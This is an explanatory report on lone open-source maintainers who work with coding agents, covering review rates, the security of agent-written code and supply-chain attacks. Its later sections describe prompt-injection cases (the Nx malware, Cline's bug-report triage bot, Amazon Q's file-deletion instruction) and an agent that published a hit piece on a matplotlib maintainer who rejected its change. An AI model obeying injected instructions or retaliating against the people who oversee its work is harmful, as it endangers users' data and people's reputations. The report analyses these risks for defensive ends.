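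The AI usage would have cost around $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that the same job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, and that in practice nobody would have done it. The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that worked before, and the team has fixed them all.

Bun gets more than 22 million downloads a month, and the new version reached users quickly. In July 2026, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the new version in his installed copy of Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

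Bun is a favourable case, though. Its developers already had a test suite with more than a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on the code being rewritten, so the agents had a precise definition of success. Bun is also not a one-person project. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and employs its team, including Sumner, who used an unreleased Anthropic model for the rewrite. Still, the rewrite shows that one person can now direct agents to write a million lines in less than two weeks, which is more than one person could read in that time.

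OpenClaw comes closer to a project that one person built with agents from the beginning. It is an AI assistant that people run themselves and message through ordinary chat apps. Willison noted that Peter Steinberger made the first commit on 25 November 2025, and less than three months later the project had 10,000 commits, 600 contributors and 196,000 stars, which are GitHub's version of bookmarks. Mofibo's listing for an interview with Steinberger, *The creator of Clawd*, puts his own output at more than 6,600 commits in January alone. He said that it might look like the work of a company but was "one dude sitting at home having fun". The interview's title quotes him as saying that he ships code he doesn't read.

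The AI Bridges' *OpenClaw*, a newsletter article from those early months, says that one person wrote roughly three quarters of the code. This is plausible, because Steinberger's January commits alone would make up about two thirds of the first 10,000 if they were all to OpenClaw. According to The AI Corner, the project had 4.7 million downloads in a single week about eight months after it started, though downloads usually include automated installations and so overstate the number of users.

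OpenClaw had 600 contributors, so it was never strictly a one-person project, and it soon became less of one. By the time GitHub introduced its caps, Vincent Koc of OpenClaw was describing a huge volume of community pull requests and the bots that the project had built to deal with spam. The early months are more informative, because hundreds of thousands of users arrived while one person was producing most of the code with agents and reading only some of it.

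Both projects are known because they are extraordinary. Nobody would interview someone who maintains a small library alone with an agent, even if thousands of other programs depended on the library.

### Has anyone counted them?

No one seems to have published a count of widely used projects that consist of one person and coding agents. The closest figures come from Bressers, who counted the maintainers of popular npm packages but did not measure agent use, and from Robbes and colleagues, who estimated how many repositories use agents but not how many people work on each one.

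Nobody knows whether lone maintainers adopt agents as often as teams do, so the number of popular npm packages maintained by one person with agents is uncertain. If they do, and a quarter of the 13,000 popular packages use agents (the middle of the range from February 2026), the number would be about 1,600, or one in eight. With the same overall share, it could be anywhere from zero, if only teams use agents, to about 3,250, if only lone maintainers do. The February figure is also old by now, and it came from a different set of projects.

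Even a correct adoption figure would count a maintainer who once asked an agent to fix a test the same as Steinberger. In the projects where Khosravani and Mockus found any agent commits, those commits made up only 6.7 percent of the total in March 2026, so the typical adopter then was probably much closer to that maintainer than to Steinberger.

Researchers could get a better count by taking the most downloaded packages, counting the people active in each over a year, and working out how much of the code came from agents. World of Code already links the different names and email addresses that one developer uses, so researchers could avoid counting the same person twice. The count would still miss agent code that a maintainer commits under their own name without mentioning the agent in the commit message.

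## Who reviews the code that agents write?

As far as public records show, often only the person who asked an agent for code reviews it, and sometimes nobody does. But the records have large gaps, and researchers disagree about whether agents' changes get less human attention than other changes.

The concern has the same cause as the limits that projects have put on outside contributions. An agent can write a fix in minutes, but the maintainer still has to work out what it does, whether it fits the rest of the project and how somebody might abuse it.

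### More changes than people can read

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) says GitHub reported in June 2026 that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month. That figure is probably for March, the month the podcast *AI & I* gave for it. In September, agents opened 110 million, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was roughly six times the March count, and agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17 percent to more than 40 percent over the same period.

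GitHub treats these figures as a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect. The figures also generally include private projects, and open source may have moved more slowly. In 1 million repositories of critical open source software, the share of pull requests with an agent as co-author rose from 2 percent in October 2025 to 10 percent in May 2026, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026). GitHub's and AI World's figures use different definitions, so the comparison is rough.

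Each of these changes may also take more work to check. GitHub found that 87 percent of pull requests started by agents changed more than one file, compared with 79 percent of the others (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). In an extreme case, Sumner's agents wrote about a million lines for Bun in 11 days. A person checking ten lines a minute, eight hours a day, would need about 208 working days to read them.

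Better agents would not remove this problem. Six authors writing for the Association for Computing Machinery accept that the quality of submissions may improve, but point out that a human still has to assess the added volume, as Zorz reported in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026).

The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open source contributors and maintainers in 2026. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, those who ran projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that close to a third of the pull requests they received were low quality or AI-generated. Across projects of all sizes, the estimate was about a quarter. These estimates include good changes written by agents, so they don't measure how much of the code was bad.

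Large projects have more reviewers, but they reported the fastest growth in submissions and the most complaints about slow reviews. Their maintainers worried more about burnout than about code quality. About a quarter of maintainers had no check for AI-assisted code. The rest mostly read it themselves or relied on knowing the contributor, which is the kind of trust that Jia Tan exploited.

People in the survey also said that AI roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut their review time by more than 40 percent. Even if both estimates are right, total review time can still grow. If developers use the saved time to write twice as many changes, and each takes 60 percent as long to review, it rises by a fifth. The gap between the speed of writing and the speed of review becomes much wider when agents do nearly all the writing.

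Other surveys and measurements also show that the load has grown. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with code review experience, and 78 percent said they had more pull requests to review since agents' changes became common in their projects. Treude and Baltes cite figures from Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work. Faros compared each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, across 22,000 developers. In the high period, the median time in review was more than five times as long, and the number of pull requests merged without any review was 31 percent higher. Faros benefits if the problem looks serious, but longer queues and skipped reviews are what one would expect when the number of changes grows faster than reviewers' capacity to read them.

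### Duma and colleagues' count

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count of who reviews agents' pull requests. They used AIDev, a public dataset of more than 932,000 pull requests by coding agents, and kept those in repositories with at least 100 stars. They checked whether each one had review comments and whether a person or an AI system had written them.

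They then compared agents with people. AIDev includes a sample of human pull requests chosen to resemble the agents' ones, and the researchers looked at repositories that had both kinds. They first had to remove 1,044 pull requests that the dataset listed as human but that bots or agents had created. This table gives the results as shares of all pull requests in each group:

| Recorded review | Agents, all repositories (33,596) | Agents, repositories with both kinds (9,616) | People, the same repositories (5,574) |
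|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| AI-only review | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People and AI | 12% | 24% | 14% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| **Any human participation** | **16%** | **30%** | **31%** |

No person left a recorded comment on 84 percent of the agents' pull requests, as the first column shows. But in the repositories that had both agent and human pull requests, people took part in 30 percent of the agents' (2,896 of 9,616) and 31 percent of the human ones (1,718 of 5,574). In these projects, agents did not lower the share of changes that people comment on, which was already low.

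Among pull requests that received some review, 8 percent of those written by agents had only human reviewers, compared with 25 percent of those written by people. People who commented on agents' changes usually did so alongside an AI reviewer, and a person who comments after an AI reviewer may be relying on its comments.

The rest of the gap comes from the other repositories. Subtracting the second column from the first leaves 23,980 agent pull requests, of which 74 percent had no recorded review and only 10 percent had any human participation. Duma and colleagues don't describe these repositories separately. Some may have had plenty of human pull requests that the sample missed, and others may be projects where one person does nearly everything through agents. The second kind matters most for the many-eyes claim, but the study can't distinguish the two.

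Duma and colleagues also did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes. Equal rates of human participation would be less worrying if projects gave agents mostly easy tasks than if agents were rewriting the most sensitive code.

### Reading that leaves no record

A maintainer can read every line of a pull request, find nothing wrong and merge it without commenting. Duma and colleagues could not distinguish this from a merge without reading, so they counted both as unreviewed. Someone who runs an agent on their own computer may also have spent an hour discussing the code with it before opening the pull request, and none of that conversation appears on GitHub.

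Some developers have deliberately moved review into those conversations. Zed, which makes a code editor, built Delta, a tool in which people write, review and merge changes while talking to agents. Treude and Baltes report that Zed turned off pull requests for Delta's repository, where 33 people had committed 570 changes by 16 September 2026. If other teams do the same, the share of changes with no recorded review could rise, even if people read every change.

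Counting comments can also overstate human review, because people can comment without reading the code. In the repositories with both agent and human pull requests, 26 percent of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with fewer than 2 percent on human changes. Duma and colleagues excluded these instructions and commands to automated systems, but counted all other human comments as review, including "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). They tried to separate such remarks from real criticism but could not do it reliably. The 30 percent figure therefore includes some people who never evaluated the code.

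### Does the person who ran the agent count?

Suppose a developer tells an agent to add a feature, reads the result and merges it. Whether anyone has reviewed the change depends on who counts as its author. The developer has reviewed it if the agent is the author, but nobody has reviewed it if the developer is the author and the agent was a tool.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that, in their sample of GitHub projects, agents' pull requests got more independent review than human ones if the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. Of the agents' pull requests, 40.1 percent were examined only by that developer. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5 percent.

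The same choice probably explains a strange result in Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026). *On Autopilot?* compares the agents' pull requests in AIDev with 174,567 human ones from the same repositories and months. Among merged pull requests that an agent opened from its own account, fewer than 2 percent had no comment or review from a person other than the opener. The share was 79 percent when a person opened the pull request with an agent's help, and 20 percent when there was no sign of AI.

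The gap in recorded review between the two kinds of AI-written change probably comes from who opened the pull request, rather than from projects examining nearly all of one kind and ignoring most of the other. With the first kind, the agent's account opened the pull request, so the person who gave the agent its task probably commented and was counted as an outsider. With the second kind, that person opened the pull request, so their own checking did not count.

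Gao and colleagues also looked at who was sending AI-assisted changes. For each project, they identified who had written the code that existed just before its first AI-assisted pull request. People who had written none of that code opened most pull requests of both kinds, 67.5 percent of those with AI assistance and 61.0 percent of those without.

The larger difference was in how projects treated them. Among merged changes from newcomers, 23 percent of those made without AI had no feedback from anyone else, compared with 87 percent of those made with AI. Projects merged the AI-assisted changes after about four hours on average. They also accepted 85 percent of AI-assisted changes from these apparent newcomers, but 73 percent of those from people who had written some of the existing code.

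Gao and colleagues suggest that newcomers may have used AI mainly for easy tasks, but some of them were probably not newcomers. The researchers measured ownership at a single moment, so anyone who joined a project afterward and came to run it would still count as an outsider. They also did not link usernames belonging to the same person. About 1,800 people opened nearly 24,000 AI-assisted pull requests, roughly 13 each, which looks more like regular developers merging their own work than occasional outside contributors. If so, the figures partly describe people who worked with an agent and had no second reader.

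More encouragingly, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, the same as for human changes. Duma and colleagues used a dataset first published in 2025, so their figures may describe an early period when people were more willing to merge agents' work unchecked.

But the two teams must have defined review very differently, because Duma and colleagues found no human participation in 69 percent of the pull requests they studied that were written by humans. Agarwal and colleagues also cite contrary work by Yu and others, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents. Whichever way the trend went, it predates the sixfold growth in agents' pull requests between March and September 2026.

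For a lone maintainer, an agent could in principle increase the amount of checking. A maintainer who writes all the code alone has no reviewer, but one who reads every line an agent writes is checking code they did not write. This helps less than having a second person. The maintainer chose the task and described it to the agent, so a mistaken assumption in the request is likely to survive the review. The maintainer also has to read as fast as the agent writes, which Steinberger said he did not try to do with OpenClaw. Such a review gives no protection against a maintainer who is malicious or whose account has been stolen.

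### What reviewers say they need

Reviewers say they are stricter with agents' code than with other people's. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same survey of 239 people, reports answers to matching questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI.

| What reviewers said | People's changes | AI's changes |
|---|---|---|
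| Tests that cover the risky behaviour are usually enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| They approve once they have reasoned through all the critical cases themselves | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If part of the change stays uncertain, they block it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| If part of the change stays uncertain, they approve it and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

Fifty-three percent of respondents said they sometimes accepted a human author's reasoning about difficult code. Only 15 percent said they would trust an AI's output because it passed the tests. More of them ran or inspected the tests for AI changes than for human changes, and some rewrote part of the code to see whether they got the same result.

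Most respondents found AI's changes harder to approve, most often because the agent did not know the project, including its unwritten rules and earlier decisions. Others missed having an author who could explain the choices, and one wrote that "there's no author intent to appeal to". About one in six of those who found approval harder doubted the supporting evidence, because an agent's tests and explanations may be as unreliable as its code.

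In the first paper, on review costs, two thirds of reviewers wanted the automated tests to pass before they started, 57 percent wanted a clear description and 42 percent wanted evidence that a known human would maintain the code. Once the tests passed, most would probably accept routine work from an AI without further explanation, such as changes to documentation (67 percent, compared with 85 percent for a person's). They were much warier when passing tests might hide a problem. If a change was described as reorganising the code without altering what it did, 52 percent would probably accept it from a person, but only 20 percent from an AI. Almost nobody would accept security-sensitive code without further explanation, whoever had written it.

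These answers are self-reported, and the question about accepting changes without explanation always covered humans first, which may have exaggerated the difference. The answers also seem to conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that most AI-assisted changes were merged without anyone else commenting. Both can be true, because strict reviewers can't object to a change that its author merges before they see it.

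A one-person project can meet some of these demands easily. It can have good tests, and a known human maintains the code. But most reviewers of AI's changes relied on careful reasoning by someone who had not produced them. That reasoning is slow, and the only person available to do it is the one who wanted the change.

### Changes that never become pull requests

All of these counts start from pull requests, but a sole maintainer does not have to open one. They can let an agent write a change and commit it straight to the project's main code. Researchers then have no pull request to find, whether the maintainer read the change closely or not at all. The counts therefore tend to miss the projects most likely to lack a second reader.

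GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits and 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to September 2026, or about 26 commits for every merged pull request. A lot of code could have skipped pull requests, but we can't work out how much from these totals, because one pull request often contains several commits and people abandon many pull requests.

Agents that work on a developer's own computer widen the gap. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 83 percent of agents' visible output on public GitHub to Claude Code, though it counts some agents by commits and others by pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus had already found hundreds of thousands of Claude Code commits but only a few thousand pull requests. So pull request studies barely cover the agent that seems to produce the most public code.

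Popularity filters remove more of these projects. Duma and colleagues left out repositories with fewer than 100 stars, but a small library can have millions of downloads and few stars, because people rarely star one that gets installed as a dependency of something else.

Researchers could fill part of this gap by starting from the software that people install. Imtiaz and Williams did this for popular packages, and they counted direct commits as unreviewed code instead of leaving them out. But their data predate the spread of agents, and they checked only whether different accounts wrote and merged a change. By that rule, a pull request that an agent opens from its own account counts as reviewed even if a lone maintainer merges it unread. A commit that an agent makes in the maintainer's name counts as unreviewed, even if the maintainer read every line. A new version of the study would have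 to count people instead of accounts.

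## How does one person working with agents change supply-chain risk?

Working with agents raises some supply-chain risks and may lower others, but researchers have measured only part of the change. They have tested how often agents write vulnerable code, and security companies have counted the packages that attackers infected through hijacked accounts. Nobody has compared projects run by one person and agents with other small projects, so applying these figures to projects of that kind is a reasonable but untested inference. There is even less evidence that agents will help patient attackers plant backdoors.

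### Flaws that nobody intended

People who give an agent a task usually describe what the program should do, and rarely what it should refuse to do. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool that imports documents from archive files. The tool can handle every ordinary archive correctly and still let a specially made one write files outside the intended folder. The person who asked for the tool will try it, see that it works and stop checking.

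To measure how often agents avoid such flaws, Wu and colleagues took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the affected code from each project and asked six agents to write it again. Each vulnerability became three tasks, in which the agents had to fill in a function, write whole files or rebuild a large part of the program. The instructions for these 450 tasks never mentioned security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether an attack on it succeeded. The agents produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1 percent.

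The results show that agents can't be relied on to meet a security requirement that nobody states. Agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unwritten rule, such as who is allowed to see what, and those that took more steps did no better. The results don't show that three quarters of all agents' code is insecure, because the researchers deliberately favoured hard cases, and somebody had already got every one of these pieces of code wrong. They also had no human programmers attempt the same tasks.

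Veracode, which sells security testing, publishes a less extreme figure. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) reports that the models Veracode tested passed its security checks 56 percent of the time on average, up from 55 percent a year earlier. The best model in its summer 2026 results passed 68 percent. Claude and GPT-6 models led the ranking by the end of October, when *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described progress as slow. Veracode gains customers when people worry about insecure AI-generated code, and its tasks are again ones where a flaw is easy to introduce.

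Agents also pick up flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to complete missing pieces of five real C and C++ projects, each of which already contained code that did a similar job. They gave agents the same tasks with a safe version of that code and with an unsafe one. Across five models, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower with the unsafe version. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 to 42 percent.

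The effect was smaller when agents wrote a new web service next to finished services that it did not depend on. Compared with working in an empty project, unsafe existing services lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points, and safe ones raised it by 4.4. Telling the agents to follow the project's style strengthened both effects. Warning them about bugs in existing code reduced the harm from unsafe services but also removed some of the benefit of safe ones.

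In one study, agents asked to check their own vulnerable code identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. When asked why they had written it that way, in 76.5 percent of cases they pointed to similar code elsewhere. An agent may therefore write safer code for a lone maintainer whose project is carefully written than for someone starting from scratch. If the project has an old, unnoticed flaw, the agent may add several copies of it. People also copy bad code, but more slowly.

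Data from real projects are more favorable to agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) searched the code added by pull requests in the AIDev dataset for risky patterns, such as passwords written directly into a program. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of the human ones. Projects later reverted 6.1 percent of the merged changes by OpenAI's Codex, 11.5 percent of those by people and 14.5 percent of those by another agent, Devin. Claude Code had the highest rate of risky patterns, 9.5 percent, but its typical pull request was almost ten times as long as a human one.

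Kraishan's method can find a password in the code, but it can't detect that a check is missing, and missing checks are much of what Wu and colleagues test. The pull requests also date from before August 2025 and come from projects with more than 100 stars, where people may have given agents the simpler jobs. The two results are therefore compatible, since agents may avoid well-known bad practices more often than people do and still fail to work out how an attacker could abuse a feature.

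### Flaws that have reached users

Some published vulnerabilities were written by AI agents. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* traces each published vulnerability to the commit that introduced it, then looks for the signature of an AI tool. It reports 74 confirmed cases, 14 of them critical. March 2026 accounted for 35 of the 74, more than all of 2025.

The 74 came from almost 44,000 advisories, but dividing one number by the other would be misleading. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count was a lower bound and not a ratio. The researchers can't detect agents that leave no signature. They also need a published fix to trace, and Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists one for only 24 percent of the advisories it has scanned. Some of the growth since 2025 must come from wider use of agents, and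 some perhaps from more people searching.

Such a count can miss a lot. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories by March, and Zhao thought agents had written much of its code, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases because most of the traces were gone.

The number has since doubled. For *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), Segal, Segal and colleagues collected every advisory that GitHub had reviewed up to 23 September 2026. OpenClaw had 629, the most of any project, ahead of Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow with 421. OpenClaw was only ten months old, and Peter Steinberger had shipped some of its code without reading it. But it was very popular and gave agents access to users' private accounts, which made it an obvious target for security researchers. As with Firefox and Internet Explorer, we can't tell how much of the count comes from having more flaws and how much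 from people looking harder for them. Either way, outsiders found these flaws when users already had the code.

### Code that its author has not read

*SWE-chat* (2026) comes closest to measuring what happens when a person lets an agent write the code. The researchers studied coding sessions that developers had agreed to make public. They ran an automated scanner on each project before and after every commit and counted the new warnings.

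| Who wrote the commit | New warnings per 1,000 added lines | Warnings fixed per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|---|
| A person alone | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| A person and an agent together | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| An agent, with the person relying on it ("vibe coding") | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced nearly four times as many warnings per line as commits written by people, while commits that people and agents wrote together had nearly as few warnings per line as human ones. This suggests that the person's involvement matters more than the presence of an agent. However, people may choose different kinds of work to hand over completely, and a scanner's warning is not a confirmed vulnerability. The researchers also did not record whether anyone read the code. Users corrected the agent after about 46 percent of prompts, whichever way they worked, but they could have noticed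 a problem such as a broken button without reading the code.

Rates per line also don't account for the amount of code. If a maintainer went from writing 10,000 lines a year by hand to producing 100,000 with an agent, new warnings would rise from about one a year to 47 at the rates in the table. Even if the agent were as careful as the maintainer, there would be 12. These line counts are invented, but a maintainer who can't keep up with reading ten times as much code has the same problem at any realistic rate.

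Many of the changes agents make are too small or harmless to matter. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports that 98.53 percent of agents' pull requests that nobody discussed made no net difference to the number of vulnerabilities detected in the project. That is reassuring about the average change, but a project that merges thousands of them will still get some that raise or lower the number.

Zhao also worries that an attacker who finds a flaw in one project could search for it in thousands of others, because millions of developers use the same few models and models tend to repeat their mistakes. This is plausible, and it resembles the problem of reviewers who all miss the same thing. But Georgia Tech counts individual flaws, so its figures don't show how often the same flaw appears in unrelated projects.

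### One account, many packages

An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account does not have to get a change past a reviewer, because the registry treats the attacker as the maintainer. In September 2025, somebody tricked one npm maintainer into giving up their login and published malicious versions of 18 packages, including chalk and debug. Together the packages had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions stayed up for about two hours.

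Later that month, a self-spreading malicious program, or worm, called Shai-Hulud appeared. It stole credentials from the computers of developers who had installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of packages those developers maintained. CISA reported that the worm compromised more than 500 packages.

Attackers have used this method several times. In August 2026, a variant called ChainDrop hit more than 400 npm packages that people normally install two billion times a month, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). The security company Aikido counted more than 1,300 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Its researchers said the attackers had taken over GitHub accounts connected to popular libraries, including Keyv and Cacheable. *GitHub Account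 Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traces infections in hundreds of packages, apparently from the same attack, to one compromised GitHub account.

The two billion figure measures how popular the packages normally are, not how many computers were infected. Many installations use an older version or a saved copy. Still, two billion a month is almost three million an hour, so a bad version can do a lot of damage within a few hours.

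The best-documented malicious releases have been available for hours, compared with 33 days for xz. In August 2025, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, were available for a little over five hours. In March 2026, malicious versions of axios, a library for sending web requests, were available for about three. Security companies scan new packages automatically, and a worm that steals credentials from everyone who installs it is much easier to notice than a backdoor that responds only to one person.

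Scanning and provenance checks don't catch every malicious release, though. In September 2026 Aikido found four new npm releases containing a Shai-Hulud program that researchers had already documented. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the program had got past npm's malware scanning. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes ten malicious versions of one package, all with valid provenance. A provenance record can show which build process produced a release, but not whether the maintainer intended to publish it.

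Working alone can make a hijacking more damaging and harder to notice, but it also leaves attackers fewer accounts to target. Lone maintainers often look after many packages. The programmer Jeff Geerling says in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (2026) that he manages more than 300 projects. An attacker who takes over an account like that gets all of them at once, and there is no colleague to notice an unplanned release. A team of five in which everybody can publish gives an attacker five accounts to try. Axios had several maintainers, and hijacking one account was enough to compromise it. A second maintainer reduces this risk only if both must approve each release.

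Infected packages have been counted, but the claim that agents make hijacking more likely is an argument based mostly on what an agent can access. An agent runs with its owner's permissions, installs packages the owner may never have heard of, and often works in environments containing the credentials that worms like Shai-Hulud look for.

### Agents that act for an attacker

An agent reads bug reports, web pages and package documentation, and it may treat an instruction in any of them as if it came from its owner. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An agent might therefore follow instructions in a hostile bug report that a human maintainer could ignore.

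In at least three public cases, attackers have tried to use agents in this way, or through the software that carries them. In the first, the Nx attack, the malicious versions contained written instructions telling AI coding tools already on victims' computers to search for files worth stealing. The attackers did not need to break into the tools to do this.

The second case concerns Cline, a coding agent with its own npm package. The company used an AI system to sort bug reports from strangers. On 9 February 2026 the security researcher Adnan Khan showed publicly that the text of a bug report could make this system run commands, and that this could expose the credentials Cline used for publishing. On 17 February somebody used a stolen publishing token to release a version of the package that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. It was available for about eight hours and was downloaded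 roughly 4,000 times. Cline confirmed that the token was stolen. The timing strongly suggests that the thief used the weakness Khan had described, but this is less certain than the theft. The harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the same access could have been used to install a much more harmful one.

In the third case, an outsider got a change into Amazon's Q Developer extension, which adds an AI assistant to a popular code editor. The change contained an instruction for the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon released it in an official version in July 2025. The company later said that an access token had excessive permissions and that a mistake in the malicious code had kept it from running. This was partly a failure of many-eyes review, since the extension's source code was public and the instruction was in plain English.

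None of these projects belonged to one person working alone, so they don't show that lone maintainers suffer more attacks. Lone maintainers may well do so, because a person without colleagues has the most to gain from an agent that sorts bug reports or updates dependencies overnight, and so the most reason to let it work unsupervised. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, point out that an agent on a developer's own laptop can reach whatever the developer can. The agent could ask permission for every command, but they expect most developers would eventually choose "allow all", because constant confirmation removes the reason for using an agent.

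That is a prediction by people who build protective software, but it fits what developers say about agents. The same paper mentions a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, a Python library for connecting programs to AI models, in which the malicious code tried to steal the keys that agents use to contact their AI provider. Sun and colleagues warn that somebody could exploit the tendency they measured by planting vulnerable code where agents will copy it. They did not test this, and they give no example of it happening.

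### Planted changes and the person who has to refuse them

An agent could now easily write useful patches, answer reviewers' questions and run false accounts to pressure a tired maintainer, which is much of what the xz attacker spent more than two years doing. Maintainers such as Andreas Kling of Ladybird have changed their rules partly for this reason. Warnings have been published about attackers using agents to earn a maintainer's trust over months and then plant a backdoor, but nobody seems to have documented a case yet.

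A clever backdoor already looks like an ordinary bug, and agents may make it easier to excuse. If a contributor's agent regularly leaves out security checks by accident, a maintainer has even less reason to suspect that a missing check is deliberate, and the contributor can blame the agent. This too is only an argument, and it is hard to test because successful backdoors would go unnoticed.

An incident in February 2026 more closely resembles the part of the xz attack that depended on pressure. A GitHub account named crabby-rathbun sent a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) noticed signs that the account was an agent running on OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer, closed the pull request. The project had set aside the issue for people new to open source, and Buccigrossi, in *An AI Agent “Helped”, Got Rejected,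 and Retaliated*, explains that its rules require a human who understands and can explain an AI-assisted change.

The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, and linked to it from the pull request. One line read "Judge the code, not the coder." It later published an apology. Matplotlib did not accept the change.

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh quotes their account in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. They had set the agent up as a kind of social experiment, to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and gave it very little guidance. When it told them about a comment on its work, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it was published. The agent's settings included a personality file that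 described it as a programming "God", with instructions not to back down when it was right. The settings did not include instructions to attack anyone.

Nobody can verify this account. Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without instructions, a 20 percent chance that its owner had directed or approved the post, and a 5 percent chance that a person had written it while pretending to be an AI. The evidence that the agent acted without instructions includes the speed of the research, the writing style and a 59-hour stretch of activity. The owner also left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

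Shambaugh thinks the difference between these explanations matters mainly to safety researchers. Under any of them, one person could attack a stranger's reputation with little effort and without being identified. The news site Ars Technica also withdrew an article about the episode because it contained quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented.

The attack was crude and failed to get the code accepted, and there is no sign that the code was malicious. The comparison with xz is still uncomfortable, because the complaints that wore down Lasse Collin were milder than this post and came from only a few accounts. Shambaugh had a team, a well-known project and a mostly supportive public. The sole maintainer of a small library would have had to decide alone whether refusing was worth the trouble.

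One easy defence for a lone maintainer is to stop taking code from strangers. A person with agents can do this more easily than Collin could. If an agent had dealt with some of his backlog, he might not have needed Jia Tan.

### Was there any review to lose?

The strongest reply to these concerns is that most open source projects had one maintainer before agents existed, and nobody was checking that person's changes. Imtiaz and Williams found that even many popular packages had no reviewed code. Someone who maintained a library alone in 2020 and maintains it with an agent today has not lost a reviewer. If they read what the agent writes, they may even check slightly more than before.

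An agent can also do work that a tired volunteer would have put off. *SWE-chat* provides some support for this. Commits that involved an agent fixed scanner warnings at about twice the human rate per line, though every group introduced more warnings than it fixed. Segal and colleagues searched the fixes behind GitHub's reviewed advisories and found direct evidence of an agent's involvement in 448 of them, with Claude appearing most often. Among these and another 21 cases with weaker evidence, 200 of the flaws were high severity and 49 were critical. The true number of fixes involving agents is probably higher, because many agents leave no trace.

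Khosravani and Mockus found that commits by agents preceded human bug fixes less often than chance would predict. We would expect the opposite if agents were filling projects with bugs that people then had to fix. They attribute the result to developers using agents mostly for bug fixes and maintenance. That is encouraging about how people use agents, but it is weaker evidence about the quality of the agents' code, and a security flaw can go unfixed for years.

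Agents' repairs are not reliable enough to accept unchecked. *SecProbe* (2026) tested agents on 353 vulnerable projects, and no agent fully repaired more than 30 percent. Many of the other projects improved but remained unsafe, which could be worse than no repair if the maintainer believes the problem is gone. Fixes can also introduce new problems. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026), a scanner flagged 21.7 percent of the 69 Copilot pull requests that were still open, even though all of them concerned security.

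Some people also hope that agents will reduce the number of dependencies. Instead of installing a package to do one small job, a maintainer could ask an agent to write the 30 lines of code, and would then have one fewer stranger's account to worry about. This makes sense for a tiny package like event-stream. For encryption or other code that is difficult to get right, it would replace code that many people use and some have examined with code that nobody has used or examined.

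In practice, AI tools seem to be adding outside dependencies rather than removing them. *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (OpenSSF, 2026) reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open source projects. Sixty percent said AI tools had increased the number of outside dependencies in their code, and 16 percent said the opposite. Fifty-eight percent said they were releasing code faster than security review could keep up. The article's writer runs a company that sponsored the survey and sells help with managing dependencies, and the answers are people's impressions, not counts. But the gap between 60 and 16 percent is large, and a likely reason is that an agent will often install a package to get something done without anyone having to consider whether the package is worth having.

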